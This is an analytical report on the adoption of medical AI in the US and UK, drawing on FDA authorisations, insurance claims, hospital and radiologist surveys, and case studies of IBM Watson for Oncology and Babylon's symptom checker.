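About a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list, 399, are imaging machines with AI built in, mostly ultrasound, CT and MRI scanners. The AI typically reduces noise in the image, reconstructs it or helps to position the patient, and it offers no diagnosis. Most of the excitement in 2016 was about programs that interpret an image as a specialist would, such as Google's retinal detector, but both kinds of device count equally on the list.

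Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries, or 76%, and cardiology, the next largest specialty, for 154. Radiology's share was 86% in 2020–2022 and has fallen since because the FDA has authorised more software for other purposes, such as finding polyps during a colonoscopy or testing for sleep apnoea at home. Lee and Youn warn that "authorization is not adoption". Eye devices are a good example, since they account for only ten entries but include one of the most heavily billed uses of AI.

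### What doctors and hospitals billed for

American doctors and hospitals bill insurers using CPT codes, the American Medical Association's standard codes for medical services. Some codes cover services that only AI performs, so researchers can count how often those codes appear in insurance claims. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for every such code created after 2015 and found 32, covering 16 procedures. They searched about 11 billion claims, mostly to private insurers, from January 2018 to June 2023.

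Only two of the 16 procedures had more than 10,000 claims. One, with 67,306, was an analysis of heart CT scans by a program such as Heartflow's, which builds a three-dimensional model of the coronary arteries and calculates how well blood flows through them. This helps doctors diagnose coronary artery disease and judge its severity. The other, with 15,097, was screening for diabetic retinopathy by a program that reads photographs of the retina and decides by itself whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Two procedures had no claims. The 16 procedures had about 91,500 claims in total, roughly one in every 120,000 that Wu and colleagues searched.

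The numbers are low partly because the billing codes were new. Half of the procedures had been billable for about a year or less when the data ended. Use was also uneven, with at least one AI claim in 71% of zip codes that had an academic hospital but only 9% of those that did not.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, followed privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023. They found 14,133 uses of AI in the care of 8,272 patients, out of 15,994,063 who were eligible for the study. Uses rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, and about three quarters of the total were the same heart-scan analysis. The share of patients reached was

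8,272 / 15,994,063 ≈ 0.05%,

or about 1 person in 1,900. A twentyfold rise in five years therefore left the great majority of patients untouched.

This share understates how often doctors use the tools where they could. Most of the 16 million people had no reason to have their coronary arteries scanned, so the AI could not have helped them. A better denominator would be the people for whom the tool is intended, and one study of retinopathy uses it. Sylvia (2024), in *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes*, describes this study, which covered nearly 5 million American patients with diabetes between 2019 and 2023. Only 4.2% had any eye imaging for retinopathy, and AI was used for 0.09% of that group, or fewer than 200 people.

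The 200 are hard to reconcile with the 15,097 retinopathy claims that Wu and colleagues found, since both teams tracked the same billing code. One explanation is that the 200 came from the records of only 62 healthcare organisations, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, and the clinics that had bought the software may mostly have been elsewhere. The study period also began two years before the code existed, which lowers the AI share. Still, even a figure many times larger would be a tiny fraction of patients with diabetes, most of whom apparently had no eye imaging in these records.

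Use is higher in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, as one would expect because its patients are more likely to have heart disease. Joshua Liao, a co-author of the Zhang study, and other researchers counted the AI services that radiologists billed to traditional Medicare. Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* that radiologists billed 83,392 of these services between 2018 and 2023 and that Medicare refused to pay for more than half. In 2023 it refused 36,572 out of 53,586, or 68%. Heart-scan analysis made up 90.7% of the services it did pay for. A researcher who counted only payments would therefore miss about two thirds of the AI services that radiologists billed in 2023.

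The widest count is in *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, by the American consultancy Manatt, which covers claims for all Medicare patients, including those in privately run plans. The number of people receiving care billed under AI codes rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023. But almost 40,000 of the 2023 patients had an AI analysis of an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) under a code that took effect only that January. Manatt suspects that a clinical trial at the Mayo Clinic is the reason, since claims jumped in the third quarter of 2023 and Minnesota, the clinic's home state, had by far the most recipients. Without the electrocardiograms, the 2023 total would be around 65,000. Even in Minnesota, care billed under AI codes reached only about 1.3% of Medicare patients, and in Vermont, the lowest state, it reached 136 in every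 million.

| Count | Whose care it covers | 2018 | 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Privately insured adults | 335 | 6,939 | 21-fold |
| Liao's team, reported by Morton | Medicare patients, services billed by radiologists only | 1,507 | 53,586 | 36-fold |
| Manatt | All Medicare patients | 4,135 | 157,956 | 38-fold |

The increases look very large partly because the first of the codes dates from 2018, so the counts start close to zero. The counts also stop in 2023, and use has grown much since then. Quartr's *Heartflow Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives 98,155 paid cases for the company in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up 89.5% on a year earlier. That is more than all the heart-scan claims Wu and colleagues found in five and a half years.

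The comparison is loose because Heartflow's figure covers all its customers and includes a newer product that measures plaque in the arteries, so one patient may count twice, while Wu and colleagues estimated that their data held about 40% of American claims. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the claims studies covered the slow early part of an S-shaped adoption curve, at least for this one product. Heartflow had 1,465 customer accounts in the United States at the end of 2025 (Heartflow, 2026).

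The range of billable procedures has grown much less than the FDA's list of authorised devices. Serif Health's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) tracks 21 groups of procedures under 48 codes, compared with 16 procedures and 32 codes in 2023. The FDA's list more than doubled over roughly the same period.

### What the bills leave out

Claims record a use of AI only if someone bills for it separately, and no one can do that for most of the devices on the FDA's list. These studies therefore do not show that the other thousand or so devices are unused.

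AI built into a scanner is the clearest example of use that claims don't record. GE sells its Critical Care Suite as part of certain X-ray machines, so a hospital that uses it bills for an ordinary X-ray. The same is presumably true of most of the 399 imaging machines on the list. A hospital that replaces an old CT scanner may start using AI on every patient it scans without anyone deciding to adopt AI.

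Other tools cannot be counted separately because they share a billing code with older software. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms dates from the 1990s, and its billing code covers both the old programs and modern ones based on deep learning. Wu and colleagues excluded all of it, as they did glucose monitors, because counting it would have swamped their figures with older software. They acknowledge that leaving out the mammogram software makes radiology underrepresented in their results, although radiology devices make up three quarters of the FDA's list.

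The stroke software is missing because Medicare has paid for Viz.ai's version through a supplement to hospitals for new technology, which doesn't use CPT codes. None of Wu's 16 procedures involves software that triages scans, although the FDA's list has 86 entries in that category.

Some tools appear in neither of the two main public records of medical AI, claims and the FDA's list. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, reportedly offered about 20 predictive algorithms in 2023. Hospitals paid for them as part of a larger subscription, and the FDA did not regulate them. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), one of Epic's algorithms, which warns that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), was running in more than half of American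 hospitals. That would make it one of the most widely installed predictive tools in American medicine. The paper also cites an independent evaluation in which the algorithm missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

Claims data are therefore best read as a minimum estimate of AI use. They are good evidence of how quickly use of a particular billable tool is growing and who gets it, but they are a poor measure of how much AI hospitals use overall. Surveys of radiologists can pick up some unbilled tools, but they rely on what people remember and choose to report.

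### Tests on patients' outcomes

An authorised device may not benefit patients even if doctors use it regularly. Windecker and colleagues, as summarised by Alshahrani, found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 authorised AI devices (56%). These studies usually test how often a device gives the right answer, but an accurate device may not change patients' outcomes.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched the FDA's summaries of the devices for trial registration numbers, and PubMed, a database of medical papers, for published results. Only 34 devices had a registered trial, and 12 of those had posted results. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or some other stand-in for health. Only three trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious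 illness or the ability to function. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34 trials.

The method almost certainly misses some trials. It depends heavily on the FDA's summaries, which can't mention a trial that began after the device went on sale, and Abulibdeh and colleagues could not open all of the summaries. They also did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They seem to have missed MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden that their own paper cites. It tested Transpara, a program the FDA has cleared, by comparing AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists. Among the trials whose location they could establish, they list none that took place in a single country outside the United States.

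Even if ten times as many devices had been through a trial with a patient-centred main outcome, they would still make up only about 2% of the total. It is less clear that AI is unusual in this respect, because Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of non-AI devices, and companies can get most of those through 510(k) without an outcome trial too.

For the two most heavily billed uses, some evidence covers more than accuracy, though not health outcomes. In an interview published in NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the health economist Anna Zink describes a study of Medicare's first AI-enabled service, the heart-scan analysis. Doctors who adopted it shifted the tests they ordered away from invasive ones. Avoiding an invasive test is worth something to a patient even if the diagnosis is the same. For retinopathy, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy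 screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 adults with diabetes whom primary care clinics at Johns Hopkins had referred to eye specialists, either on a doctor's judgement or because of the AI's result. AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients attending eye care. Attending is a necessary step towards saving someone's sight, but the study did not measure sight.

Mammography software has been on sale long enough to have a fuller record. The first radiology entry on the FDA's list, from 1998, is a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies of such programs suggested that they could improve detection by up to 20%, but later research found no tangible benefit to women, according to Wu and colleagues. They cite changes in how radiologists worked with the software and clinics' move from film to digital images as explanations.

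## Predicted and actual use in hospitals and imaging departments

Surveys of hospitals and doctors can find some AI tools that don't appear in insurance claims or on the FDA's list. They also measure roughly what the forecasts usually predicted, the share of hospitals, doctors or patients that AI would reach by a certain year.

### What the forecasters predicted

IDC, a market-research firm specialising in information technology, made the boldest predictions. *IDC releases top 10 predictions for healthcare* (Ratchinsky) reprints its list for 2016. The third prediction was that by 2018 doctors would use "cognitive solutions" to find "the most effective treatment for 50% of complex cancer patients", which would cut both mortality and cost by 10%. IDC didn't define a complex cancer patient or specify whose mortality would fall. The eighth was that by 2018, 30% of healthcare systems worldwide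 would "employ real time cognitive analysis to provide personalized care", using each patient's clinical data and evidence about outcomes.

The firm's next list used a different unit, healthcare applications. Becker's Hospital Review's *Prediction* reports IDC's view that by 2019 more than half of them would draw on data from connected devices and "leverage cognitive capabilities to detect patterns". Checking this would require a list of all healthcare applications and a way to weight them, since otherwise a records system that runs a whole hospital would count the same as an app with 50 users. Software companies can also add a pattern-detecting feature much more easily than they can get anyone to use it.

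In 2017, HIMSS Analytics, the research arm of a health IT society, asked healthcare organisations about their own plans for AI. Sullivan's *Half of hospitals to adopt artificial intelligence within 5 years* reported that 4.7% already used AI, 10.6% planned to adopt it within 12 months, 23.5% within two years, and 24.7% in three to five years. About a third therefore intended to start within two years and 59% within five. The headline presented these intentions as a forecast and referred to "hospitals", although the survey covered "healthcare organizations". There were only 85 respondents, so the 4.7% were four organisations and the third were 29.

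Other forecasts gave a date without a quantity. Intel (2018) reported that 54% of 200 American healthcare decision-makers expected "widespread adoption" of AI within five years. Forrester's *Cognitive Healthcare Applications Will Reach Global Scale By 2025*, an undated summary from a firm that advises companies on technology, doesn't define "global scale". It also puts the start of commercialisation no earlier than 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the sales Frost & Sullivan estimated for 2014.

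Most of the Topol Review's timeline is still in the future. The review also estimated how much staff time digital technologies could free, but those figures are not adoption forecasts. Health Education England's *Topol Review FAQs* describes them as "high-level estimates based on hypothetical scenarios" that assume the technology matures and the NHS adopts it throughout England. Slow adoption would not prove them wrong, but it would make them much less useful for planning how many staff to train.

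Some prospective buyers were more cautious. In 2017 the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC and a partner organisation set out to survey 35 of the largest American health systems. Nearly two-thirds of those that responded rated AI a low or very low priority for 2018.

### How much AI was already in use

Estimates of how many hospitals were using AI when these forecasts appeared varied widely. HIMSS Analytics found 4.7% in 2017. The trade publication HealthLeaders found that 22% of respondents' organisations had a software platform with some AI capability in late 2019, up from 14% in September 2017. A December 2017 survey by the research firm Reaction Data, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, covered 133 people, mostly managers and doctors in imaging departments. Of those who worked in hospitals, 23% had already adopted machine learning for imaging. Intel's figure for April 2018 was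 37%, though most of the organisations it counted used AI only to a limited extent.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning took hold in healthcare during 2017* (Sullivan, 2017) gives the highest estimate, with 86% of hospitals using "some form" of AI. Sullivan had reported the 4.7% figure for the same outlet earlier that year. Depending on which survey is used, a forecast that half of hospitals would use AI by 2022 had either already come true or required a roughly tenfold increase in five years.

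### American hospitals

The best figures for the United States come from the American Hospital Association's annual, government-funded survey of hospital IT. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 66% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2023 and 71% in 2024. Predictive AI here means risk-prediction software that displays its results in the hospital's electronic records.

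The survey question covered "machine learning or other predictive models" and gave APACHE IV, a statistical score for patients in intensive care, as an example of the other models. A hospital that uses only a conventional risk score therefore counts as an AI adopter. Most forecasters who wrote about cognitive computing meant something more novel.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. It is impossible to tell whether use of predictive AI rose or fell from the earlier figure of 71%, because both the survey questions and the way the percentages were calculated changed. The new survey asked separately about AI inside and outside the records system, and 57% of hospitals had predictive AI inside it, which is the closest match to the old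 question. The new percentages also include hospitals that answered "don't know" in the denominator, whereas Chang and colleagues left them out.

If every organisation in the HIMSS survey had followed its plans, 39% would have been using AI by 2019, including those that already were, and 64% by 2022. In *How Are US Hospitals Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Bin Abdul Baten found that only 18.7% of American hospitals had adopted AI in 2022. But this figure covers just five operational purposes, such as scheduling staff and predicting demand, and excludes diagnostic and other clinical tools.

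Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. They therefore expected half of hospitals to be using it by the end of 2025. The table compares each group's plans with the later surveys.

| Whose plans | Use if every plan came true | Later measurement |
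|---|---|---|
| HIMSS Analytics, 2017 | 39% by 2019 | 22% in late 2019 (HealthLeaders) |
| HIMSS Analytics, 2017 | 64% by 2022 | 18.7% in 2022, operational uses only (Bin Abdul Baten); 66% in 2023, including older risk scores (Chang and colleagues) |
| HealthLeaders, 2019 | 53% by late 2022 | As above |
| Everson and colleagues, 2024, generative AI only | 56% by 2025 | 61% within the records system, 77% anywhere (Richwine and colleagues) |

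Actual use after two years was slightly more than half of what the HIMSS respondents forecast. Their five-year forecast was about right if older risk scores count as AI, and far too high if only the operational tools count. Use of what the respondents meant by AI was probably between those two figures, so their forecast was likely a few years early.

Hospitals' plans for generative AI were only five points too low when compared with the 61% figure, which is the fairer comparison because the 2024 survey covered generative AI integrated with the records system. Richwine and colleagues use the 77% figure instead, and write that it "far exceeded" what hospitals had planned.

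Hospitals' plans predict adoption fairly well, probably because a hospital counts as an adopter once it switches on one tool, which may come with software it already has. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 80% used models from the supplier of their records system. Chang and colleagues also found that 90% of hospitals using the leading supplier, Epic, had predictive AI, compared with 50% of those using any other. The figures were 86% for hospitals in a larger group and 37% for independent ones. A forecaster in 2016 could have predicted adoption well from Epic's plans for its next few releases.

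### Radiologists, and the problem of who answers

Forecasters expected AI to arrive first in radiology. In the Reaction Data survey, a further 38% of hospital respondents planned to adopt machine learning for imaging within two years, which would have brought the total to 61% by the end of 2019. A few months later, the American College of Radiology surveyed its members. Stempniak reports in *Only 30% of radiologists currently using artificial intelligence* that about 30% of the 1,427 respondents used AI in their clinical work. The comparison is rough because the earlier survey mostly asked managers about their hospitals, while the later one asked individual radiologists, some of whom may not use the AI their hospital has.

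Among those not using AI in 2020, 80% saw no benefit in it, more than 70% had no plans to pay for it, and 20% expected to pay for it within five years. Ridley's *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* reports that the college's researchers contrasted the modest level of use with "initial predictions".

A European society asked the same question about AI use in 2018 and 2024. *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports that 138 of 675 respondents (20.4%) used AI in their clinical practice in 2018, and 274 of 572 (47.9%) did in 2024. Another 30.4% of the 2018 respondents planned to use it. Together with the existing users, they made up 50.8% of respondents, close to the share using AI six years later, although those planning to use it were not asked when they would start.

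The low response rate limits what these figures show. The society emailed about 28,000 members in 2024, and 2% completed the survey, compared with 2.8% in 2018. The answers alone show only that at least 274 members, or 1%, used AI. Any estimate for the whole membership depends on how closely the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

Radiologists who answer a survey about AI probably differ from those who don't, because someone who uses AI every day is more likely to spend ten minutes on a questionnaire about it than someone who has never seen it. Suppose a quarter of radiologists use AI and users are three times as likely to respond as non-users. The 25 users in every 100 radiologists would then send in as many responses as the 75 non-users, and the survey would find that 50% use AI. A survey result of 48% is therefore compatible with a true figure of about 25%, and a larger sample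 would not correct the bias if people chose to respond in the same way.

Zanardo and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection probably makes their results unrepresentative. They suggest that members who felt they knew too little about AI may not have responded, and that people with strong views for or against it may have been more eager to respond. More than half of the respondents worked in university or teaching hospitals.

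The increase between the two surveys is more trustworthy than the level of use reported in either one, since a bias that affected both surveys in the same way would not by itself make use appear to grow. But the mix of respondents also changed. The 2024 survey included radiographers, who operate the scanners, and the share of respondents who were not radiologists or trainee radiologists rose from 1.3% to 23.6%.

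The American hospital figures are more reliable because about half of hospitals respond (51% in 2024). If none of the other hospitals used predictive AI, the true share that year would be roughly 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 85%. That range is still wide, and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the hospitals that don't respond are more often small, rural and independent. Hospitals of these kinds also use AI least.

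Researchers correct for uneven survey response by weighting. They estimate each hospital's probability of responding from characteristics such as size and location, then weight each respondent by the inverse of that probability. For example, a small rural hospital with a one-in-four chance of responding counts as four hospitals. Huang and colleagues point out that this corrects only for characteristics the researchers can measure. If hospitals with an enthusiastic IT director are more likely both to buy AI and to answer the survey, the weighted figure will still be too high.

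Response rates can also be low for particular kinds of hospital. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* reports response rates to the AI questions in the association's main 2024 survey, which is separate from the IT survey. The rates were 57.7% for not-for-profit hospitals (including government ones), 31.3% for those owned by private-equity firms and 25.2% for other for-profit hospitals. Any estimate for the last group would be based on answers from 105 of its 417 hospitals.

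The Royal College of Radiologists provides the cleanest measurement, which is also the closest NHS equivalent to the American figures. It surveys the clinical directors of every radiology department in the United Kingdom, and all of them respond. Its *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, published in June 2026, reports that 75% of departments were using AI in the 2025 census, up from 69% in 2024. By comparison, 55% of American hospitals reported using AI to help interpret images in 2025. Self-selection can't have inflated the British figure, but a department counts as using AI even if only one team uses one program on one kind of scan.

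### Routine use and results

Forecasts did much worse when they predicted that AI would become part of ordinary care or change its results. IDC predicted both for cancer, and expected AI to help choose treatment for 50% of complex cancer patients by 2018. The nearest later measure comes from the 2025 hospital survey, in which 41% of American hospitals said they used AI to recommend treatments. A hospital counts towards this figure if it uses such software for any disease, however rarely, so the share of complex cancer patients whose treatment it helped to choose is presumably far lower. The survey doesn't measure mortality or cost.

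IDC was right to expect AI in cancer medicine but wrong about which task it would take over. In 2025, 81% of British cancer centres used it to plan radiotherapy. The software outlines the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, and an oncologist checks the outlines before treatment. Of these centres, 76% said it reduced their workload, a far higher share than for any use of AI in radiology. Outlining is tedious and a doctor can easily check the result, whereas choosing the best treatment is a judgement that may take years to prove right or wrong.

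IDC's prediction that 30% of the world's healthcare systems would use real-time analysis to tailor each patient's care held up no better. In late 2019, a year after the deadline, only 22% of organisations in the HealthLeaders survey had a platform with any AI capability, which is a much weaker condition than using it in real time for each patient. Systems elsewhere were unlikely to be far enough ahead to make up the difference.

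Surveys of particular tools also show how limited use can be. In the American College of Radiology's 2020 survey, practices were using 40 of the more than 80 algorithms the FDA had cleared by then, along with 27 they had built themselves. According to Health Imaging, no single commercial algorithm had a utilisation rate above about 9%. By 2025, American hospitals that used AI reported an average of more than nine of the 16 uses listed in a survey. Their use had become much broader, but the survey didn't measure how many patients each tool was used for.

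The effect on radiologists' work has been small. The European Society of Radiology's *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists' practical experience with AI* reports on 276 radiologists who had practical experience of AI. Of those who used it for diagnosis and answered the question about workload, 22.7% had seen a significant reduction and 69.8% had seen none. The society called the overall impact "rather modest" compared with initial predictions.

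The British census suggests that this had not changed much by 2025. The most common use, in 58% of departments, was helping radiologists spot features of interest on scans. Drafting reports was the use most likely to reduce workload, but only 11% of departments had tried it, and only 24% of those said it did so. Even at that rate, fewer than 14% of all departments (24% of 58%) would have found that the most common use reduced their workload. The college concluded that AI was not yet reducing radiologists' workloads overall.

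Radiologists who haven't used AI still expect more from it than its users report. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a 2026 study of 215 members of the American Society of Breast Imaging. About 47% had implemented AI for detecting breast cancer, and another 11.2% planned to. The researchers asked users what effects they had seen and non-users what effects they expected.

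| Effect of AI | Non-users who expected it | Users who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer women called back for more tests | 59.3% | 34.7% |
| Fewer biopsies | 36.4% | 9.1% |
| Less burnout | 56.0% | 29.4% |

The figures are radiologists' impressions, not counts of recalls or biopsies. AI users and non-users also work in different places. If practices with low recall rates were the first to buy AI, for example, they had less room to improve, and the non-users might be right about their own clinics. The two groups had similar views about whether AI improves patients' outcomes.

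Even so, the gap is notable because the non-users are specialists in the field and could have asked colleagues about the software, which nearly half of those surveyed already had. IDC had no such experience to draw on in 2016, when it predicted that AI would cut deaths among complex cancer patients by a tenth within two years.

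## What IBM Watson Health and Babylon promised and delivered

IBM marketed Watson for Oncology through its Watson Health division. Both IBM and Babylon, the London company behind the symptom-checking app, made public predictions with numbers and dates. By the end of 2023, IBM had sold most of Watson Health and Babylon had collapsed, but both had met some of their numerical targets.

### IBM's targets

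In January 2017, IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said that by the end of the year Watson would "have figured out what causes 80% of cancers in the world" (World Economic Forum, 2017). In February she told a health IT conference that cognitive healthcare "is mainstream, it's real and it's here" (MedCity News, 2017). In a June television interview covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*, she said that Watson technologies would affect 20,000 cancer patients by the end of the year.

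The claim about 80% of cancers seems to be a garbled version of a more modest prediction. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reprints a September 2017 investigation of Watson for Oncology by the health news site STAT. IBM executives told STAT that by the end of the year the software would offer guidance on 12 cancers, which make up 80% of the world's cases. They were predicting which patients a doctor could ask about. The software ranks treatments and doesn't investigate what causes cancer.

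IBM came close to the modest version of its promise. Its software covered seven cancers when STAT was reporting and 13 by July 2018, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). An IBM speaker quoted by Fudzilla said those 13 made up about 70% of cancer types, so the company may have missed its 80% target.

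IBM also met the patient target, at least by its own count. John Kelly, a senior vice president, wrote in a reply to critics that IBM's three cancer tools had reached 84,000 patients, nearly twice as many as six months earlier (Healthcare Innovation, *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*, 2018). The total at the start of 2018 was therefore above 42,000, more than double Rometty's figure. But "reached" could mean only that someone had entered a patient's details, and 84,000 is less than half a percent of the roughly 18 million people who develop cancer each year.

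The revenue was probably small too. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. At those prices, 84,000 patients would bring in between $17 million and $84 million in total, before consulting fees. IBM told STAT that it saw health care as a $200 billion market over the next several years.

### How Watson for Oncology worked and who used it

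A nurse entered a patient's details, or the software extracted them from the medical record for a clinician to check. The software then sorted treatments into its three groups, from recommended (green) to not recommended (red), and searched the medical literature for studies to show beside them. IBM's marketing emphasized the literature. In its 2016 annual report, IBM wrote that Watson had "ingested nearly 15 million pages" of journals and textbooks. According to STAT, though, the ranking came entirely from training by a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. They taught the software which treatments they preferred, and it did not learn from whether patients lived or died.

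STAT's reporters sat in on a session about bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors had little evidence but still had to assign the colours. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended the result as "a very unapologetic bias", arguing that the hospital's long experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. That is a reasonable argument for consulting Sloan Kettering, but some customers believed they had bought something broader, which a doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida described as "a worldwide consultation".

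Watson was most useful where there were fewest specialists. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. This may have helped, but IBM had completed no study of Watson's effect on patients. Specialists elsewhere found it less helpful. A hospital in Copenhagen dropped the project after its doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases. In South Korea, the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer wasn't covered by the national insurance system.

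Counts of hospitals are hard to interpret because IBM changed what it was counting. In September 2017, more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, two of them in the United States. In July 2018, Advisory Board reported that 230 hospitals were using it. A few weeks later, Kelly wrote that the three cancer tools together were in use at 230 "hospitals and health organizations", so the figure for Watson for Oncology alone was probably lower. Kelly's figures average about 365 patients per organisation since the tools went on sale. Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage* says the *Wall Street Journal* reported in the same month that more than a dozen partners and clients had halted or shrunk their Watson oncology projects.

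### The MD Anderson project

IBM's best-known early partner in medicine was MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas. From 2012 they worked on a separate product, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which was meant to read patients' records and suggest treatments. In February 2017 the university published an audit showing that MD Anderson had paid IBM $39 million and the consultancy PwC another $23 million for the project. The IBM contract had started at $2.4 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM’s AI Ambitions* (2017).

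For this money the hospital got pilot versions for leukaemia and lung cancer. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the auditors, who found that no one was using the system in patient care and that no other hospital had tried it. IBM had stopped supporting it in September 2016. The agreement then in force prohibited its use in treating patients, except as needed for testing. The pilots ran on the hospital's old records system, and nobody had updated them to work with its replacement, Epic.

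IBM replied that the auditors had assessed procurement, not whether the system worked, and that the system had reached 90% accuracy in lung cancer. The first point is fair, since most of the criticism concerned purchasing. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that the hospital had skirted the university's rules. But a tool can be accurate in a pilot and still be unfit for use. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their acronyms, errors and shorthand, was "a lot harder than anyone thought". By her account, a lack of data finally stopped the project, because even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which kinds of patient respond to which treatment.

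### Studies of agreement with doctors

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched the treatment local doctors chose. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea. In the eight that allowed the comparison, 81.5% of 1,807 patients received a treatment that Watson had marked either "recommended" or "for consideration". Agreement was 52.7% when only "recommended" treatments were counted, across all nine studies and 2,463 patients.

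Watson for Oncology's rate of agreement with doctors also varied between hospitals treating the same disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement in 250 cases at a Shanghai hospital, while *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* reports 66.9% in 175 cases. High agreement doesn't show that the software improved anyone's treatment, and doctors would have had little reason to pay for software that always agreed with them, except to save time. Low agreement is ambiguous too, because the doctors may have been wrong.

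*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme et al., 2021) paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments that doctors at Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok had given. Where the two differed, a panel of oncologists judged them without knowing which option was Watson's. Of 313 pairs, the panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 (24%) and the doctors' in 47 (15%). Both counts include 28 pairs in which it rejected both options. When the panel found both acceptable but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times.

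Watson therefore did only somewhat worse than the doctors. The test was biased in both directions. The panel worked at Bumrungrad and defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's own practices, which favoured its doctors. But several of the researchers worked for IBM, and the study included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand.

### Internal criticism and the sale

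In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Andrew Norden, then a senior doctor at Watson Health, had presented inside IBM in June and July 2017, around the time of Rometty's television interview. According to Advisory Board's summary, the slides described recommendations that conflicted with national guidelines. In one example, Watson suggested a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. A doctor at Jupiter had told IBM that the hospital bought the system "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases. STAT also reported that one or two doctors had trained the system for each cancer, using invented cases instead of real patients' records.

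Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the unsafe recommendations came from system testing and had not gone to actual patients. It defended the use of invented cases by saying that old records reflect outdated standards of care. IBM said it had improved the product through 11 software releases over the previous year. These replies do more to answer the charge that Watson had harmed patients than the complaints from customers that it wasn't useful.

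IBM later discontinued Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics businesses to the private-equity firm Francisco Partners for a reported price of more than $1 billion. The new company, which Francisco Partners named Merative, included the insurance-claims data of Truven, which IBM had bought for $2.6 billion in 2016, and the medical-imaging software of Merge, which IBM had bought for about $1 billion. The parts that survived were mostly established businesses that IBM had bought, whose customers needed records, databases and image viewers whether or not Watson worked.

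### Babylon

Ali Parsa founded Babylon in 2013 to put affordable health care "in the hands of every person on earth". Its app had a chatbot that asked about symptoms, suggested possible causes and advised users where to seek care, and it also offered video appointments with human doctors.

In June 2018 Babylon announced that its chatbot had scored 81% on questions like those in the final exam for British family doctors, against an average pass mark of 72% over the previous five years. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, objected that Babylon had used revision materials, which might not represent the real questions. The college added that no algorithm could do what a family doctor does.

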